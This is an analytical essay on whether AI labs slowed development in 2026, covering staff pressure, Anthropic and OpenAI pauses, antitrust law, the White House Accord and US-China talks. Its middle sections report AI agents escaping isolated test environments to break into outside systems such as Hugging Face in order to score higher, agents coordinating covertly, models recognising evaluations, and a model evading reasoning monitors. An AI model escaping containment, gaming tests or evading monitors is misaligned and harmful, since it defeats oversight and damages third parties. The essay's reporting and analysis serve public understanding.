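Coxon's resignation explains the date of Amodei's essay better than OpenAI's disclosure does. The essay came four days after the resignation and more than seven weeks after the disclosure. By then, with midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Coxon added to the political pressure, so he may have influenced the executives more through voters and legislators than through his former colleagues.

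Pressure from staff does not explain Musk's endorsement. At most 18 of the first signatories worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so few, if any, can have come from his company. Commercial interest may also have played a part. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit that applies to every company hurts the leader less than its rivals.

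Most likely, faster progress and the break-in changed what the executives believed, and the resignation made them say so that week. The July statement probably had a smaller effect. It gave rivals a phrase they could all use and showed each of them that the others' senior scientists were worried too.

Better evidence could test this. Drafts of Amodei's essay from before September 8 would show that he had already decided, and so would earlier negotiations with the outside evaluators he promised to admit, since a secretive company needs time to arrange badges and laptops for outsiders. If staff pressure was decisive, Anthropic's records should show a rise in resignations or rejected job offers between July and September. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn accounts of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, and California's suit over the break-in could do the same for OpenAI's decisions this summer.

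### What employees can and cannot do

Employees have no legal authority over a release, but a lab cannot easily replace the few people who know how to train a frontier model. OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, when their threat to leave forced the board to take Sam Altman back. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter did not threaten to leave.

Even a credible threat to quit would be more likely to slow one lab than the whole industry. If Anthropic's 533 signatories had left for OpenAI, Anthropic would have slowed down and OpenAI might have sped up. To slow the whole field, researchers would have to leave it, as Coxon did, or act together at every major lab. Coxon urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), but one departure does not leave a lab short of people.

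Employees can also influence companies less publicly, through recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He is praising his own company and gives no figures, but this feedback could plausibly spread practices that cost little to copy. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

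Employees also know things that outsiders cannot find out. Coxon, for example, could report that models recognize when researchers are testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of the work. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. According to The Hill, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies. Employees who keep to such agreements can say that they are afraid but cannot describe the evidence, which leaves a regulator little to act on.

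Money discourages employees from speaking out or leaving. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Colleagues who had been at Anthropic longer had more to lose, particularly as the company prepared to go public. It had filed its prospectus by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's employees protected the value of their shares when they demanded Altman's return, but employees who demand a slowdown may reduce the value of theirs.

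AI may further weaken the employees' leverage. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. For now, that could make each remaining expert more valuable, because someone has to direct the work. But if AI systems learn to do the research as well, a lab could keep operating after losing many of its researchers. The signatories want a way to slow automated research, but their threat to leave will carry less weight as it advances.

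### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees won a clearer victory in 2018. Google had agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used it to identify objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

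Google's staff asked for something Google could grant on its own. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, although executives had hoped it would lead to larger ones, so dropping it hurt Google less than losing valued engineers would have. The employees who signed the 2026 statement want the whole industry to be able to slow down. No chief executive can deliver that alone, and it could hurt every lab far more than dropping the contract hurt Google.

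After the victory, Google still completed the existing contract, and the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. No law or contract had bound Google to the pledge, so the company could drop it without its employees' consent.

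In 2026, during Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI is used, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

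## Companies that held back their own models

The employees who signed the July statement wanted governments to make a slowdown possible, but their employers could slow their own work without government help. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each did so more than once, by withholding finished models, stopping training runns or restricting what their own staff could use. Both companies had promised in writing to pause under certain conditions and had specified when they might not.

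### What the labs had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the open letter. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for handling dangerous microbes, and listed the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build stronger models before it had the safeguards they required.

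The policy was more precise than the open letter, because it tied a pause to a particular danger and let the pause end once the safeguards were ready. Supporters hoped regulators would copy it. They also thought it gave a lab a commercial reason to do safety research, since the lab could not build its next model otherwise. Critics replied that safety frameworks made it seem acceptable to keep scaling, and that many people who endorsed them in public privately thought scaling should stop altogether. Some accused Amodei of using the policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

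Anthropic rolled back the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would still "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only until it either had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer had a lead over its rivals.

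Under that rule, a company two months ahead can wait two months. Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and the promised delay gets shorter as competitors catch up, which is when a lab is most tempted to cut corners. The revision also shows how weakly a written promise may bind a lab under California's SB 53, which requires a lab to follow its published plan only until the lab changes it.

OpenAI had written its own exception a year earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

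OpenAI's reason for allowing itself to relax its safeguards was that they protect people less once a rival has released the same capability without them. That is true, but it lets the least careful developer loosen everyone else's standards. OpenAI must still be more protective than that developer, but this limits the damage only a little, because a lab whose rival has no safeguards can meet the requirement with very few.

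Both exceptions assume that a company cannot solve the problem by holding back on its own. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What they held back in 2026

| Began in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About two months | Release of Fable 5, with filters against hacking |
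| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
| August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | Unknown, since OpenAI had not announced a date | Release as GPT-6 Astra |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A training environment without internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | About seven weeks | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
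| Fall | Anthropic | General release of some models, and full internal use of one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January |

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos lasted longer than any other completed restriction of known length. In April the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, only to chosen organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the decision was its leaders' judgment about one model.

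The restriction ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that provided the safeguard it had lacked in April. Until then, the company gave up sales to the general public, but its own researchers could still use Mythos.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's restraint followed an accident in July, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability got out of an environment meant to isolate them and broke into outside systems. The targets included Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. The agents were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios.

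METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to join mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume, according to its August 18 notice.

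Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, played no part in the break-in. But on the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Its earlier models had reached only High. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

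The August 18 notice disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behavior that scores well. The model often uses real tools on its own at this stage, so it has more chances to do harm than one that is only learning to predict text. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company tried smaller runs and looked for evidence that the model would behave well.

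OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the cause. In July Altman blamed the break-in for a pause in training. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The August 18 notice gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons. The July pause must have been a response to the break-in, since OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until August.

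The August slowdown may not have been entirely voluntary, because OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level and SB 53 made the framework binding. Fortune described the slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The halt clause, written before the danger appeared, therefore had some effect.

The effect was limited, though, because the framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has worked out suitable safeguards. The company listed its new controls in the same notice in which it announced the danger, so work on Astra that met those controls could continue without a break.

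The new controls included a way to stop individual jobs. Automated monitors track what a model does and raise alarms, paging the safety, security and research teams for the most serious ones. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

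The slowdown also delayed Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the model. By the fall, customers were using it under the name GPT-6 Astra.

### The second escape

The improved security failed within about a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment again on the weekend of September 19. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an internal model getting around safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

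OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. The pause covered reinforcement learning and staff use of the most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

This time OpenAI changed the basic design by moving frontier training into an offline environment, and it had its strongest models attack the barriers, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways out of hardened systems, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

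The September escape suggests that OpenAI ended its August pause too early. It resumed work when it thought its safeguards were good enough, but they were not. OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart training in August or October, whereas Cruise had to convince a regulator that it had fixed the problem.

On September 28, while training was still stopped, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR attributed the decision to researchers' concerns about security. By the measure used for the other cases, the restraint lasted about seven weeks, until customers got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

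The evidence that the successor was safer is mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale. The two scored about the same on most of OpenAI's other tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when OpenAI was evaluating it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than afterwards, which makes the good results harder to trust. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

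### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and news reports differed on what it had delayed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had paused the release and also pushed back training. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the six-week delay applied to the public release. Ortutay (2026) mentioned only a delay in training in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

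Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three separate decisions:

- Anthropic had meant to start pre-training its next model in November and put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.
- It "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches, because the filters it uses to catch misuse were not good enough for more capable models.
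- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting what staff could do with it while testing continued.

The six weeks therefore apply to training. Amodei did not name the models or give dates for the other two decisions, so it is unknown how long they lasted. The restriction on internal use is unusual because a lab normally still benefits from a model it withholds from customers.

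Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed training "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No accident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the company is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

Some readers doubted that the pause was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key paragraph on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had promised it so publicly.

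Labs keep their training schedules secret, so the suspicion is hard to rule out from public information. Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, are better placed to check. According to Johnson, Anthropic has admitted evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They could in principle find out whether a large run was under way, and perhaps whether Anthropic had ever planned one for November.

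The company also reassigned staff, which is harder to fake. Nolan reported that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A delayed run can start in January with little lost except time, but losing senior engineers will probably slow a team for longer.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. A newly listed stock can jump for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it also doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any pause. Investors had little reason to worry about this one because every current product stayed on sale.

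Amodei announced another restriction the same day. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is a small, experimental step against recursive self-improvement, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

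Steps of this size did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can pull others toward better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic's racing also pulls others into racing, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". The events of 2026 support part of each argument. OpenAI also slowed down, but mainly because its agents had escaped and its own framework called for a halt.

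Anthropic's written policy does not explain its behavior in 2026 very well. The company said the policy had not required it to restrict Mythos. In November it set itself a higher standard than before, although its lead was slim. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest public model on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. Amodei and his colleagues were willing to do more than they had promised. An outsider trying to predict the next pause would learn more from their opinions than from the policy, but their opinions can change faster than the policy can.

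### Whether the pauses slowed anything

The pauses delayed particular products. Customers waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class and about seven weeks for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also postponed some launches.

Despite these holds, AI companies kept publishing results and releasing models that autumn. On October 6, five days after restarting training, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. By November 19, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol, and Google had added two models called Hydrogen and Neon.

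Google's models had also escaped from test environments that summer, according to Johnson, but Google released new ones faster than before. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth release in seven weeks. On October 28, while OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, although only selected users could try it. Within weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed Google's latest release, so holding Astra back did not leave OpenAI behind Google for long.

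The number of releases is weak evidence about the pauses, however, because models released in November may have finished most of their training before August. Measurements of research speed are more useful. On November 5, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, made with access to the company. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

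The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. METR published its figures before Amodei announced the delay in training, so they cannot measure the delay's effect. But if Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier speed, a rate within METR's range, it would have to stop all development half the time to return to its earlier pace.

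OpenAI's records also support this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company published its history of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual rules relating a model's loss to its size and data would have suggested a slower decline.

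METR's figures show rapid progress in pre-training, which OpenAI's announced pauses mostly did not cover, but they do not prove that the pauses failed. Much of the period METR measured came before the summer, and OpenAI had mainly stopped reinforcement learning, which takes place after pre-training. A two-week halt in reinforcement learning might not affect the loss, even if it delayed the finished model. Anthropic is the only company that announced a halt to pre-training, and that halt was still under way in early December.

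Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tried to predict the effect of Anthropic's measures. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model. The table gives the model's median results. The rows on waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
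|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pre-training | 2 to 3 days until AI reaches dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

A six-week delay amounts to only a few days because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running experiments, improving methods and doing post-training. When the large run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned in the meantime.

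Lifland cautions that the estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain, and he suspects that the model slightly understates the effect of the pre-training delay. He also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which gives him a reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Yet he called the 14-day wait "non-negligible", which suggests that he was not determined to dismiss Anthropic's efforts.

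If he is roughly right, the waiting period matters more than the delay in pre-training, though it attracted fewer headlines. The delay happens once and leaves researchers their best tools. The waiting period would apply to every model that advances the frontier, and would keep the newest one from being used to speed up AI progress.

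## The labs' attempt to slow down together

A waiting period slows AI research most if every lab observes it, but Anthropic can impose one only on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei had already proposed a way to bring in the other labs. He set out three steps, the first of which Anthropic could take alone. The second needed the whole industry, and the third needed other governments.

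First, every frontier lab would give embedded evaluators continuing access. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

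The evaluators would make it possible to check the other two steps. A lab has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody independent can see the rival's training runs. Under Amodei's proposal, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

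### What the rival labs promised

Three rival chief executives endorsed the essay that day. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the plan without committing their companies to anything. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

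The chief executives agreed in September that slower was better, but apart from Altman's promise, their statements were only opinions. They left out most of what a working agreement would need, including the requirements Anthropic had itself described in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Several leading labs in more than one country would also have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

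The table shows how far each part of the plan had got by early December. None of it was legally binding.

| Part of the plan | What was promised | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | METR, SecureBio and Accenture have started work |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | The same | Unclear |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings of six companies | Companies agreed to meet |
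| A limit on the speed of progress | Support in principle | No joint limit |
| Talks with China | A dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments agreed to set them up |
| Limits shared with China | Nothing | No agreement |

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on the step it controlled. It announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, and on October 15 it said that METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators moved in at Anthropic, which has no veto over their conclusions. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer.

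Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the lab's own staff are using it, and a lab's monitoring may have many gaps that no test of the model would reveal. Apollo tests models for a living and is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the break-in supports its argument, since the agents escaped during a test inside OpenAI.

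The first results show the limits on what an outsider can tell the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

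Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic said the deletions were meant to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That makes sense for a company trying to slow a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would delete much the same passages. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return could not inspect the evidence either.

Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. A joint project of that size fits poorly with the standard, even if neither company pays the other. Anthropic acknowledges that there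 are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Embedded evaluators also have no power to stop a training run, since their job is only to verify and report.

### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

The second step ran into antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. Suppose the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread. Each still sets its own price, but bread becomes scarce, so customers pay more, as they would if the bakeries had agreed on a price. American courts therefore treat agreements to limit output much like agreements to fix prices.

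The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". For most agreements, courts apply a "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without considering why the companies made them. Limits on output are a standard example, as Felstead explains. A coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

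A good motive might not protect the labs, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition produces better results, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

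Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any sale. But a lab could find out only by risking years of litigation, and if it lost, it would owe triple damages.

The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The first three rows of the table are versions of that scheme, and the last is Felstead's preferred solution.

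| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product |
| The labs promise one another to pause | High, because a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
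| A statute requires the labs to stop | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also make it look like a cartel by helping a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The pauses of 2026 carried little legal risk because each company decided on its own, but for the same reason no company could count on the others to pause.

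### The subscribers' suit and the waiver

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. The endorsements help them a little, since rivals do not usually call for slower development within hours of one another. But sharing an opinion is different from promising a competitor to hold back. Companies may also do the same thing for separate reasons, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled against telephone and internet subscribers who had inferred a conspiracy mainly from several companies' similar behavior.

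The AI labs acted differently that fall. Google released models faster, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different reasons. The antitrust suit was eleven weeks old in early December, and such suits often last for years. Even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against the next joint meeting.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. Both positions make sense because they concern different kinds of work. A lab can admit evaluators, isolate its test environments or hold back a model on its own, but Amodei's second step requires competitors to agree on a speed limit, which they cannot do without antitrust risk.

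In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead is more sympathetic to a pause but also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use safety talks to hide ordinary collusion. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

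The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could realistically issue guidance, because they had already opened an inquiry into how competitors may work together. The labs would then know what those two agencies are willing to tolerate. But the guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers from suing. To remove that risk, Congress would have to change the law or order the labs to slow down.

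### The White House Accord

President Trump first responded the day after the essay, dismissing the fears and talking about winning. Sixteen days later, he brought the companies to Washington to sign a safety document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord dates from September 29, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, a name he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

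Amodei and Musk signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
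2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The third layer is a weaker version of Amodei's first step, because an outside auditor may not have the same access as an employee. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which is a small part of his second step. The point of his essay was to limit how fast a company may improve its models, and none of the four layers does this.

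The accord has no enforcement and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The signatories left open the possibility of later laws and disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

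On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a reason to doubt self-policing, because the first two layers of the accord depend on executives listening to such warnings.

A signed promise may still have some legal weight. California is already suing OpenAI partly for allegedly deceiving people about its controls, and a company that ignored a pledge made at the White House could face a similar claim. But the accord does not solve the antitrust problem. No law requires the companies to follow it, so if they used one of their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace, they would still be competitors agreeing to restrict output.

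### What the United States and China agreed

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

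The two governments have not agreed to any of these. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI". The two governments planned the next round for November.

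AI was one item on the summit's long agenda, which also included tariffs, coal and rare earths. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, which suggests that neither side was ready to promise the other much.

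Verification would be the hardest part of a limit on the speed of AI development. From outside a data center, a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one, whereas satellites can photograph a missile silo. Each government would probably need inspectors inside the other's labs. Anthropic has only just begun to work out what evaluators from its own country may see, and it still doesn't let competitors see much of what those evaluators find.

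### Arguments against the plan

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that a company under that pressure should not set the rules. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead in November. OpenAI postponed its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

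Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors governments place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can only publish a critical report. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, went further and accused Amodei of making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

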